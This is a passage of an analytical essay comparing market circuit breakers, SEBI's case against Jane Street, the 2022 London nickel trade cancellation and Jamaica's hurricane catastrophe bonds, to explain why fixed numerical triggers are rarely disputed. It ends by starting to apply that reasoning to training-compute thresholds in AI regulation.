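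Jane Street paid the deposit and denies manipulation. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose and fell regardless of the firm's trading, and that they had risen when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). If true, this would weaken SEBI's account of those days without disproving it, because a share can rise while one firm sells if others are buying more.

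The firm also says that two earlier surveillance reports, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own staff, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both reports covered trading from January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January 2024. SEBI formed a new team in December 2024 and issued its order seven months later.

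The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated anything. The recent hearings were about Jane Street's request for order logs that identify the other side of its trades. SEBI says these are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. The tribunal reserved its decision on the request on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and SEBI said it was still investigating. The deposit had lifted the trading ban, but in early October the firm had still not resumed trading in India.

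Neither side claims that the exchange miscalculated the Bank Nifty. They disagree about why the index moved and what the firm intended, and more than a year of proceedings has not settled either point. A circuit breaker avoids this kind of argument because it triggers regardless of cause or intention.

### What it would cost to push the S&P 500 down 7%

A rough estimate of the sales needed to reach the first American threshold starts with the value of the index. Its freely traded shares were worth about $50 trillion at the end of 2024, when the index stood at about 5,882. The index closed at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, so those shares are now worth roughly $62 trillion, assuming the scaling number has changed little.

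The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated how far money entering or leaving the stock market moves prices, in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They found that each dollar moved from bonds into shares raises the total value of the market by about five dollars. Many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so few investors buy much more when prices fall. The price must therefore drop a long way before the market absorbs a large sale. With their multiplier of five, the sales needed for a 7% fall are:

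$62 trillion × 7% ÷ 5 ≈ $870 billion

A multiplier of three would give about $1.4 trillion, and a multiplier of eight about $540 billion. The figure would be far higher in older textbook models, where other investors readily buy shares that become slightly cheaper. At the central estimate, a seller would need to sell about 2.4 million E-mini futures contracts, each worth $50 times the index.

The seller would lose only part of the $870 billion. If the price fell steadily during the sales, the average sale price would be about 3.5% below the starting price. If the market then recovered fully before the seller bought everything back, the loss would be about 3.5% of $870 billion, or $30 billion. That $30 billion is more comparable than the $870 billion to the 0.6 billion rupees that Jane Street lost on shares and futures.

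### Why a thin or panicking market could need far less

Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier is estimated mainly from money flows over months, whereas a circuit breaker responds within seconds. Over such short periods, the price depends on how many people are ready to buy. The futures sale before the Flash Crash of 2010 was about $4 billion, in a market worth about $10 trillion. The multiplier implies a fall of 0.2% for a sale of that size, but share indexes fell another 5% or so within minutes as buyers withdrew and other firms sold.

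A manipulator could also wait for a bad day. If the S&P 500 were already down 6%, pushing it down the remaining percentage point would take about $124 billion of sales by the same formula, and perhaps much less if frightened investors also sold. Automatic sell orders and funds that must sell after a fall would push prices down further. The $870 billion figure is therefore a guide for a calm market, and a smaller sale might trigger a halt on a bad day.

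Manipulation with little money is easier to imagine in thinly traded shares. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), SEBI accused two small related firms in September 2026 of using futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid shares and profit on options. The alleged trades needed far less capital than Jane Street's.

### Twelve shares compared with five hundred

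How hard an index is to move depends less on how many companies it has than on how its weight is spread among them. In January 2024, six banks made up 88% of the Bank Nifty. If the other six had not moved, those banks would have needed to rise only about 1.5% on average to lift the index by 1.3%. Under rules SEBI issued in 2025, investors can trade options on an index of this kind only if it has at least 14 members and none exceeds 20% of its weight. Adding two small banks would barely hinder a manipulator, but capping the weight of the largest might make the index harder to move.

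The S&P 500 is also concentrated in a few companies. The six largest make up roughly a third of its value, so if nothing else moved, they would have to fall by about 21% on average to lower the index by 7%. In a sudden attack, the price bands on individual American shares would pause trading in each company long before it fell that far. A manipulator would do better to sell index futures, and arbitrage would spread the fall to hundreds of shares.

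The American exchanges made the breaker more expensive to trigger on purpose by basing it on an index instead of a single fund or futures contract, whose price can jump on its own. A burst of futures selling moves the index only if it changes the prices at which people trade the underlying shares.

### Who would gain from a halt

Jane Street's alleged scheme made money because a lower index made its options worth more. A trader who bet against the S&P 500 would also gain from a 7% fall, but the fall would halt trading in shares, options and futures, so he couldn't take the profit or buy back what he sold. During the fifteen-minute halt, buyers may realise that nothing is wrong with the companies, and prices may recover before he can act.

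Some people could still want a halt for its own sake:

- Someone could have placed a bet that pays out if the market stops.
- A firm facing demands for cash might hope for a few minutes to find it.
- A hostile government might want the disruption and not care about the loss.

The first two would usually gain too little to justify tens of billions of dollars in losses and a likely investigation. The financial cost would deter a hostile government less, particularly if it could find a cheaper method than selling shares.

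The incentive to move an index on purpose depends on what the trigger does as well as what it measures. Under China's 2016 rule, a 7% fall closed the market for the day, which could fix a closing price that other contracts depended on. Traders have less to gain from triggering a short halt that doesn't fix a price.

### False news and true prices

Moving an index with false news takes far less money than moving it by trading. On 23 April 2013, hackers took control of the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07 p.m. that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within three minutes, briefly losing some $136 billion in value, and recovered within a few more minutes once the AP and the White House denied the story. Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier implies that a trader would have had to sell about $27 billion of shares to cause the same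 fall.

A false report on 7 April 2025 moved prices much further. Shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs, and the S&P 500 was down as much as 4.7% that morning. Shortly after 10:00 a.m., social media accounts claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The claim came from a television interview in which Hassett had said nothing so definite. CNBC repeated the report on air, and Reuters also published it. Within minutes the index was up as much as 3.4%, but it lost that gain within about half an hour as the White House called the report fake.

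That rise could not have halted the American market, because its breaker responds only to falls. But at its low that morning, the index was only 2.3 percentage points above the first threshold, so a false report of bad news that moved the index as much as this one did could have caused a halt. In 2013, the index was up about 1% earlier in the day, before the false tweet. The drop therefore took it back only to roughly the previous close, about seven percentage points above today's first threshold.

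In both cases the news was deceptive but the index was accurate, because people really did buy and sell at the prices used to calculate it. A trader who sold because of a false tweet could show that the tweet was false, but the index would still have fallen. If the index were instead calculated from a mistyped share price, a trader could show the correct price, and the exchange would have to admit that the threshold had not been reached.

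The circuit breaker therefore triggers on a true price whatever the cause, so losing traders have one less reason to dispute a halt. An exception for falls caused by false news would give them that reason back, because somebody would have to establish what had caused the fall, and whether the news was false, while the market was still moving. That could be difficult. The tariff report, for example, was false on Monday morning, but on Wednesday Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

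Because there is no such exception, anybody who can deceive enough investors can set off the trigger. This risk is tolerable for the first American threshold, because a false alarm stops trading for only about 15 minutes. That is longer than the whole April 2013 episode, so investors would have time to learn that the report was false before they traded again. If a trigger's response lasted months, a deceiver would have much more to gain, and the people harmed would have a stronger reason to demand an investigation of the cause.

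## The London nickel market in March 2022: a discretionary halt that ended in court

When the price of nickel doubled in the early hours of 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) had no preset price or percentage at which trading had to stop. Its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, had to judge whether the market had become "disorderly", which neither the exchange's rules nor the law defined. He halted trading at 8:15 a.m. At 12:05 p.m. the exchange announced that it was cancelling every trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Two trading firms sued over the cancellation.

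### The short positions behind the rise

The exchange's main nickel contract is for metal to be delivered in three months. A firm that sells such contracts without owning the metal has a short position. It gains if the price falls and loses if the price rises, and it can close the position only by buying. If it is short 1,000 tonnes, each $1,000 rise in the price per tonne costs it $1 million.

In a short squeeze, many firms with short positions buy at once to limit their losses, which pushes the price up and forces others to buy too. The best-known firm with a short position was Tsingshan, a Chinese metals group that faced very large losses, according to City AM's *London Metal Exchange looks to ‘strengthen’ its position after winning nickel case*. The High Court judgment in *Elliott Associates L.P. and other and Jane Street Global Trading* (Swift and Bright, 2023) cites a review of the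 ten largest short positions, which firms had spread across an average of five brokers each. Only two were entirely on the exchange. The rest were partly or wholly in private contracts that the exchange could not see.

Rising prices also forced these firms to find cash. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees every trade, so it collects deposits called margin from its member firms when prices move against them. On Monday 7 March the price rose 69%, nearly five times the next largest daily rise in 20 years. LME Clear demanded about $7 billion that day, and three members paid late.

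The table shows what happened next, in London time and dollars per tonne.

| Time | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, official close | 48,078 | |
| Tuesday, 1:00 a.m. | 49,208 | Electronic trading opens |
| 4:49 a.m. | 60,000 | Staff switch off the exchange's price bands |
| 6:08 a.m. | 101,365 | Highest price |
| 6:33 a.m. | 80,010 | |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above 80,000 | Trading stops |

### What the exchange knew when it halted trading

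Chamberlain woke at about 5:30 and had decided by 5:50 that the market was disorderly. He and his colleagues had considered Monday's rise orderly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened the supply of nickel, but he could find no such reason for Tuesday's rise. He did not know that his own staff had switched off the price bands, or that a short squeeze was driving the rise, although newspapers had reported on Tsingshan's position. According to Swift and Bright, he relied on his knowledge of the market and some internet research on his phone.

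At 7:24 a colleague sent round an estimate that members would owe another $19.75 billion in margin by 9:00. The exchange expected at least five members to default and thought four more were at risk. If they defaulted, LME Clear would have to take over their short positions and buy nickel to close them. Adrian Farnham, who ran LME Clear, described a "death spiral" in which this buying could raise the price and cause more defaults.

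The exchange halted trading under a rule that let it do so after a "significant price movement during a short period". The rule set no minimum size or speed for the movement. Nickel trading resumed on 16 March, after Tsingshan secured support from its banks.

### Why it cancelled the morning's trades

The next sentence of the same rule let the exchange cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", which the law limited to exceptional cases. At 9:00 Chamberlain, Farnham and at least 23 other executives met online for 52 minutes to discuss four options:

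- Let the trades stand and collect margin at Tuesday's prices, which meant demanding the $19.75 billion.
- Let the trades stand but calculate margin from Monday's closing price. Members would then have owed another $570 million according to the Court of Appeal, or $750 million according to the High Court.
- Let the trades stand at adjusted prices.
- Cancel the trades.

Everyone who spoke rejected the first option. Farnham rejected the second because LME Clear might not hold enough margin to cover a default. If a member with a short position had paid margin based on $48,078 and then defaulted when nickel cost $80,000, LME Clear could have faced a shortfall of about $32,000 per tonne. The executives thought adjusting prices would be unfair because traders might never have agreed to the new prices, so cancellation was the only option left.

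They also had to choose which trades to cancel. Nobody could say when on Tuesday the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the last time he was sure it had been orderly, the end of Monday's trading. This meant the exchange also cancelled trades made soon after Tuesday's opening, when the price was only about 2% above Monday's close. Nobody had known the cut-off when they traded, which was also true of the trades that American exchanges cancelled after the Flash Crash.

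Each cancellation helped one side of a trade and hurt the other. If a firm had sold a tonne at $80,000 and the price later returned to $48,078, cancelling the trade would have cost the seller $31,922 and saved the buyer the same amount. Many buyers were firms trying to close short positions. The members who could not have paid the margin also gained.

Elliott, an American hedge fund group, was among the sellers. In 2021 it had bought options to buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, so it could sell at Tuesday's prices for a large profit. It said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in net profits. Jane Street, the firm that SEBI later accused of manipulation in India, said it lost about $15 million.

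### What the firms argued in court

The High Court heard the two claims together and dismissed both in November 2023. An Elliott spokesperson said the ruling raised "fundamental questions" for firms trading on British exchanges, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Elliott appealed, but Jane Street did not. In October 2024, Lord Justice Males gave the Court of Appeal's reasons for dismissing Elliott's case in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange*, and the other two judges agreed.

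The two sides agreed on the prices but disagreed about whether they showed a disorderly market. The firms' expert, Andrew Dodsworth, a former head of market operations at the exchange, said a market was orderly if traders could access it, orders were matched, prices were published promptly and nobody was abusing it. By this definition, a steep rise caused by a short squeeze was not disorder. The exchange offered no definition and said the question was a matter of expert judgment. Chamberlain had asked whether supply of or demand for the metal itself could explain the price.

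Swift and Bright accepted his approach, partly because it fitted guidance from an international body of securities regulators. That guidance lists a "rational relationship between consecutive prices" among the features of an orderly market, and names large, unbalanced short positions as a possible cause of disorder. But the judges held that exchanges could reasonably define an orderly market differently, perhaps even as Dodsworth did. Two exchanges might therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same prices.

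A circuit breaker triggers regardless of why prices fell. But Chamberlain judged Monday's 69% rise orderly and Tuesday's rise disorderly because of what he thought had caused them, so the firms could argue that he had misunderstood the cause.

Elliott made four other main arguments:

- **The exchange lacked the power to cancel.** Elliott said the exchange could cancel trades only after a technical malfunction, and only under a published policy. Males replied that those restrictions came from rules on trading by algorithm, which did not cover Elliott's trades. He added that it might even be undesirable to define exceptional cases in advance.
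- **The procedure was unfair.** Members worried about margin had telephoned Chamberlain, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades, but he never asked Elliott for its views. The court thought the decision too urgent for a meeting open to every affected trader. The notice of the halt had also warned that the exchange might reverse trades, which left nearly four hours for objections.
- **The exchange should have used Monday's price for margin.** The court accepted Farnham's reason for rejecting this and thought he was probably right. LME Clear did use Monday's price once the trades were gone, but by then it no longer had to guarantee them.
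- **The cancellation took Elliott's property.** The law protects exchanges from most claims for damages, so Elliott needed this human rights argument to win any money. The court accepted that its unfinished trades could count as possessions. But Elliott had agreed to rules that allowed cancellation, so its right to the profit had always depended on the exchange not lawfully using that power.

The courts had to decide whether the exchange had acted lawfully, not whether cancelling the trades was the best choice, and they gave its specialists considerable room for judgment, especially in an emergency. This made the claims hard to win, but two well-funded firms still brought them. Males went further than he needed to, saying that if Tuesday's market was not disorderly, it was difficult to see what would be.

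### The price bands that staff switched off

The exchange had numerical limits on nickel prices that morning, called price bands, which rejected orders too far from a reference price but let other trading continue. One set moved with the latest trades and was meant mainly to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms. A wider, "static" set was also meant to slow other kinds of sudden price movements.

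The *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how staff overrode both sets of bands. On Monday 7 March the static band stopped trades for the first time in any metal. Staff in Hong Kong, where usually only two people watched the market overnight, widened the band's maximum from $2,350 to $6,000. By 4:49 on Tuesday the bands were still rejecting genuine trades, so the staff switched them off. They believed their job was to let such trades through, and the exchange had not trained them to call their managers when a price rose sharply. The price then rose by about $41,000 in 79 minutes.

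The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor controls, or about $11.9 million according to *UK watchdog fines London Metal Exchange over handling of 2022 nickel crisis*. The fine was the FCA's first against a British exchange, and it was reduced by 30% because the exchange settled. The exchange was not fined for cancelling the trades.

The regulator and the High Court disagreed about how much the bands had mattered. Swift and Bright found that switching them off had no real effect on the price, because traders could already get a rejected trade accepted by confirming that they meant it. The FCA said the exchange's failures had let the price rise "much more quickly than would otherwise have been possible", FOW (2025) reported. The exchange accepted that its systems had made the rise faster, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*.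 This admission came five months after Elliott lost its appeal, but an earlier admission might not have helped Elliott, because Males had said that the market would have been disorderly even if switching off the bands had sped up the rise.

The bands lacked many of the features that make a circuit breaker hard to dispute. The exchange had never told traders that the static bands existed, and junior staff could change the limits during trading. The exchange kept no reliable record of the changes and took more than two months to tell the FCA that the bands had been switched off.

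### What a fixed price limit would have changed

When nickel trading resumed on 16 March, the exchange limited daily price moves to 5% above or below the previous close. It widened the limit to 15% within days. The exchange also began collecting weekly reports on large private positions, and in 2023 it announced better monitoring and an improved method for setting the limits.

A 15% limit would have made Tuesday's prices impossible. Nickel closed at $28,919 on Friday 4 March, so the highest price allowed on Tuesday would have been:

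28,919 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ $38,245

With a 15% daily limit, nickel would have needed nine trading days to pass $101,365. Firms with short positions would have had more time to find cash or arrange loans, and the exchange would have had no trades at $80,000 to cancel. Elliott could have complained that the limit was too low, but it would have had no cancelled sales on which to claim lost profits.

The limit would not have removed the short positions, though. Once the price reached the limit, few people would have sold nickel that they expected to be worth more the next day, so firms trying to close their short positions might have been unable to buy. Prices in private contracts could have kept rising, and LME Clear would have been calculating margin from a price that was too low. A fixed limit would have made the exchange's decision easier to predict, but some members might still have defaulted.

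### Why the cancellation went to court and the halt did not

Chamberlain ordered the halt at his own discretion, and it lasted almost eight days, but neither firm criticised it in the High Court. On appeal, Elliott objected to it only so far as it depended on the finding that the market was disorderly. Discretion alone therefore does not explain the lawsuit. The firms also had little reason to attack the halt, because they had already sold at high prices and would have kept their profits if the trades had stood.

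The cancellation took a known sum from each seller and spared a particular buyer the same amount, so Elliott could add up its trades and name a figure. A 15-minute halt applies to every trader, and the losses are usually smaller and harder to prove, because a trader who wants compensation has to guess what price he would have got without the halt.

We can't tell from the nickel case how much of the dispute came from the lack of a numerical trigger. If the exchange had published a rule that cancelled all trades more than 50% above the previous close, Elliott could not have argued about the meaning of "disorderly" or the choice of midnight as the cut-off. But Elliott might still have sued over whether the rule was lawful, because hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake.

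## Why these triggers are rarely contested: the cases compared

In all six market cases, people agreed on what the prices had been. In the four circuit breaker cases, those prices determined whether trading should stop. In the India and London cases, somebody still had to decide what the prices meant, and firms that lost money challenged those decisions in a tribunal or a court.

The table compares nine properties that might explain the difference. India and the nickel market had no automatic trigger, so the lower rows for those two cases describe SEBI's order against Jane Street and the London Metal Exchange's cancellation of trades. The ratings for the cost of moving the metric are rough judgements.

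| Property | US 1988–2012 | China 2016 | US 2020 | South Korea 2026 | India 2025 | Nickel 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public metric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Price yes, "disorder" no |
| Many independent parties produce it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Cost of moving it | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Calculator has no stake | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
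| Numerical threshold set in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No decision at the moment of firing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Short, reversible response | First halt only | First halt only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rehearsal | Unclear | Unclear | Four times a year | Unclear | – | No |
| Scheduled review | Planned but neglected | None before withdrawal | From 2022 | Unclear | – | – |
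| Main dispute | Threshold, response | Threshold, response | Threshold, response | Response, mainly the sidecar's | Cause and intention | Meaning of "disorderly", cancelled trades |

The outcomes correspond most closely to whether the trigger used a number fixed in advance and whether it fired without a fresh decision. All four circuit breakers had both properties, and the two cases that led to litigation had neither. The outcomes correspond less closely to the length of the response. In 1997 and in China, the second halt ended trading for the day, yet nobody denied that the index had reached the threshold. Six cases picked for their differences can't prove much, and because the two properties always occur together in these cases, the table can't show which matters more.

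Having an independent party calculate the index seems to matter less than one might expect. The Korea Exchange calculates the KOSPI itself, and the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges own the company that calculates the CSI 300. An exchange loses fees when trading stops, so it has little reason to report a false fall. Anyone with the share prices could also expose a false index.

Rehearsals prevent arguments about the response. The American price-feed operators test the breaker four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two of the tests. In 2019, while preparing their first test of how to reopen the day after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that their plans differed, according to the MWCB Working Group. They agreed on a single procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September. If they had discovered the difference after a real crash, traders could have complained that one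 exchange had let its customers sell before another did.

### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or official settles afterwards. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule. A ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what it forbids only when a judge applies it to her.

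The 7% threshold is a rule, whereas the London exchange's power to cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate" was a standard. The exchange's executives decided what counted as appropriate only after every affected trader had traded, so Elliott could argue about what should have counted.

Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they make most sense where the same question comes up often. A rule suits the American breaker because, although it rarely fires, traders have to take it into account far more often. A fund manager who plans to sell shares on a bad afternoon needs to know whether the market might close before she finishes, and a rule lets her work that out without guessing what an official would do.

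A rule will sometimes catch cases it shouldn't and miss cases it should catch. The 1997 thresholds stopped a market that still had plenty of buyers, and the 2010 thresholds did not stop the Flash Crash. People then argue about the threshold while rewriting the rule for the next crash, when hardly anyone knows whether they will gain or lose from it. A trader who commented on the 7% proposal before 2012 could not tell whether he would be a buyer or a seller on 9 March 2020. That makes it easier to agree than it was for the two sides of a nickel trade, who knew to the dollar how much they would gain or lose from each decision.

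Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how complex a law is from when its content is set. A complicated rule can still be fixed in advance, as a circuit breaker with a separate threshold for the first 15 minutes of trading would have been. A simpler rule leaves fewer details for people to get wrong or argue over.

### What a court can check

Economists who study contracts distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify, as Oliver Hart and John Moore did in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A homeowner and a builder may both see that the plastering is poor, but if a judge can't tell good plaster from bad, a contract that ties payment to its quality is hard to enforce. They would do better to base payment on something the judge can check, such as the date the work was finished.

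A 7% fall is easy to verify. A judge could compare the published index with the previous close, and if somebody doubted the index, an expert could recompute it from trading records. A lawyer can run the same checks before filing a claim, so a trader with no evidence of an error has little reason to sue. This ease of checking probably explains the lack of disputes over the reading better than any special trust in the index company.

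The dispute over Jane Street's intentions in India is close to the opposite case. The firm knows why it bought bank shares, but SEBI has to infer the reasons from its trades. The nickel case falls in between, because both sides saw the price double but the judges had no single definition of "disorderly" to apply.

A condition that a court can verify is often only a proxy for what people care about. A fall in an index, for example, is a proxy for the breakdown that the Brady task force feared.

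### Why 7% and not 8%

Neither theory explains why the industry settled on 7%, but Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point helps. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only special advantage as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it.

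People who must agree may likewise settle on an option that stands out, even if each would have preferred another. One committee member might want a threshold of 5% and another 10%, but both can accept the 7% that every firm has already built into its software. The task force members who came to accept early-morning halts in 2020 did so as the rule became familiar, which fits this account.

The theory explains more about why a threshold lasts than about why people accept the readings. Exchanges are bound by their rules and do not have to guess what the others will do. A conspicuous threshold can also coordinate people in a harmful way, as the 7% threshold probably did in China.

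### Cheap halts, legal immunity and speed

One less flattering explanation is that a 15-minute halt may cost too little to fight over. Even the $1 million or so that one firm lost in the early close of 1997 might not justify a lawsuit against an exchange, so the market cases can't rule this out.

American exchanges are also hard to sue. They do regulatory work that the SEC would otherwise have to do, and courts give them absolute immunity from private claims for damages over that work. In the Second Circuit's *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq Stock Market, Inc.* (2005), an investor sued over the timing of Nasdaq's announcement that it would cancel certain trades. The court held that the immunity applied even when fraud was alleged. In an earlier case, a company sued the dealers' association that ran Nasdaq for removing the company's shares from the market with less than a day's notice. A judge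 found the association immune even though it might have acted in a "capricious" manner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Strengthens Power of Nasdaq Regulators*.

This immunity could well discourage lawsuits over a halt, but it has limits. Technical failures disrupted Facebook's first day of trading on Nasdaq in 2012, and investors sued. According to Steptoe's *Judge Sweet Dismisses Some But Not All Claims Against NASDAQ*, a law firm's summary, the judge separated Nasdaq's decision not to halt trading from its earlier design and testing of the software, and immunity did not protect the exchange from claims over the design and testing. A trader hurt by a false halt might therefore have a claim if badly tested software caused it, and a dispute over the reading would be about that kind of error. The party that claims immunity also has to prove that it applies, as the Eleventh Circuit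 noted in another case involving Nasdaq.

Immunity also does not stop people from suing or complaining. *FINRA's 'Absolute Immunity' Claim Fails, Broker-Dealers Say* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two brokerage firms were arguing in court that FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, was not immune to their claims. British law protects exchanges from most claims for damages, but Elliott sued anyway. American traders criticised the 1997 thresholds to the SEC, and they could also have told it that the Dow's level was wrong. Korean and Chinese investors, to whom American case law does not apply, did not dispute the readings either.

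American exchanges also halt single stocks at their own discretion. *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018) studied these halts from 2012 to 2015 and found at least five on 97% of trading days, with an average price move of 11%. It cites a newspaper that called the reasoning behind the halts a "mystery". The same exchanges carry out market-wide halts, but the reason for those is clear because a set fall in the market triggers them automatically. The study did not count disputes, so it only suggests that discretionary halts are contested more often.

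Speed is the weakest of these explanations. A trader can't stop a halt that begins within seconds, but he can object the next day, when the records still exist. Elliott's case, for example, ended more than two and a half years after the nickel trades. Speed does limit what an objector can ask for, because the market has reopened by the time anyone has checked the index, and no regulator can restore the 15 minutes of lost trading.

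### A hurricane bond with $150 million at stake

Jamaica's catastrophe bond is a better test of whether people accept a reading only because little depends on it. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance and earn interest on it. If a severe enough disaster strikes, the government keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

The World Bank (2024) issued the bond to insure Jamaica for $150 million over four hurricane seasons. The terms divide the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. A storm has to pass through a box with its pressure at or below the threshold. The payout then rises with the storm's strength from 30% of the bond, or $45 million, to 100%. Artemis' *Jamaica returns for $150m+ World Bank cat bond*, from a trade publication on such bonds,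 gives the modelled chance of a payout as 2.34% a year. Over four seasons, that is:

1 − (1 − 0.0234)⁴ ≈ 9%

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* put the storm's central pressure at 959 millibars at its closest. The storm had crossed two of the bond's boxes, where pressure had to fall to 950 and 940 millibars to trigger a payout, so Jamaica received nothing from the bond. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960. Conor Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, that a track 15 kilometres further north, or a pressure 10 millibars lower, would have brought Jamaica at least $45 million.

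Jamaica had good reason to question the measurement, because so much money depended on so small a difference. Its finance minister nevertheless accepted that the storm had not triggered the bond, according to Artemis' *Jamaica cat bond price down slightly*. Some dealers lowered their offers for the bond to between 90 and 95% of its face value, which Artemis attributed to a small chance that the storm data would be revised. Older bonds had relied on records that forecasters took weeks or months to finalise and sometimes changed, whereas Jamaica's used the US National Hurricane Center's working record, which is available soon after a storm. A bond's terms therefore have to specify which version of a published measurement counts.

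The critics objected to the bond's terms. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported that the government had declared the whole island a disaster area, while investors in such bonds had earned about 20% in 2023. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024) noted that damaging hurricanes in 2021 and 2022 hadn't triggered Jamaica's previous bond either. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, called the conditions "hard and specific" and the bond costly. Jamaica was paying $10.5 million a year for it, while the modelled average payout was 1.5% of the bond, or $2.25 million a year. The cover therefore cost more than four times what Jamaica could expect to receive. Investors always want extra for the risk of losing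 everything, but the complaint about the price is reasonable.

Meenan replies that the bond worked as intended. Beryl cost Jamaica about 1.1% of its annual output and was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, while the bond was meant for a disaster expected about once in 42 years. The government's own costs were between $85 million and $200 million, and it could draw on other insurance and a $207 million credit line. The historical record is too short to say how rare Beryl's damage was, as Meenan accepts, but once in five years is far more often than once in 42.

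Ahmed and Rambarran want to combine measurements with "soft" triggers, such as a declared state of emergency, and point out that some lenders to governments already do this. But a government has to repay a loan, so it gains less from declaring an emergency too readily. If a declaration had been enough to trigger the bond, Jamaica's government could have awarded itself at least $45 million of the investors' money, and the investors would have had good reason to contest its judgement.

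Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with an estimated pressure of 892 millibars at landfall, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). Ten days later the World Bank (2025) announced that an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, had checked the storm's pressure and path against the catastrophe bond's terms and that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. According to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*, 15 investors had funded the bond and the money was due by 1 December.

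The Hurricane Center later revised the landfall pressure to 897 millibars, as The Weather Network's *305 km/h* reports. The five-millibar change did not affect the payout for Melissa, but in a storm close to a threshold it could have decided whether Jamaica received $45 million or nothing.

No investor appears to have challenged the payout. In May 2026 the World Bank sold a $200 million replacement bond, again with a trigger based on the storm's path and intensity, and investors wanted to buy more than it had first planned to sell (World Bank, 2026). Both sides were willing to rely on the same kind of measurement again, even though Jamaica had missed a payout by 15 kilometres and investors had lost $150 million.

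This is strong evidence against the idea that people accept a reading only when they lose little by it. Speed can't explain their acceptance either, since both sides had weeks to object. But the parties had chosen to sign the contract, and the investors were professionals who hold many such bonds and expect some of them to fail. People who never agreed to a trigger might be less willing to accept it.

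The bond's weakness is basis risk, the chance that the trigger does not match the loss. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You describes it as the trade-off for a fast payout based on rules. Circuit breakers have the same weakness.

### Tests for an indicator

Ahmed and Rambarran cite a general list from the Centre for Disaster Protection, which wants triggers to be reliable, timely, resistant to manipulation, cost-effective, legitimate and mutually agreed. The cases above suggest more specific questions for an indicator in any field. Some concern the reading:

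- Can people obtain or recalculate the number without relying on those whom the trigger would restrain?
- Does whoever reports the number gain or lose from the result?
- Would moving the number on purpose cost more than anyone could gain from the response?
- Do the terms say which version of the measurement counts, and when it becomes final?
- Can somebody apply the condition without interpreting a word such as "disorderly" or establishing a motive?

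Others concern the threshold and the response:

- Will the number still track the danger in ten years, and after people learn what happens at the threshold?
- What would a false alarm cost the people it affects, and could they recover it?
- Have those who must act rehearsed the response, and has anyone set a date to review the threshold?

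## Training compute: an exact number that outsiders cannot see

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already based AI triggers on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations avoids the kind of argument over a word like "disorderly" that followed the nickel halt. But outsiders cannot see a model's total the way any trader can see the S&P 500, because only the developer has the records of the training run.

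### How to count the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that the computer adjusts during training. The developer splits the training text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. It then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustment. Training compute is therefore roughly:

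6 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

Meta published both figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

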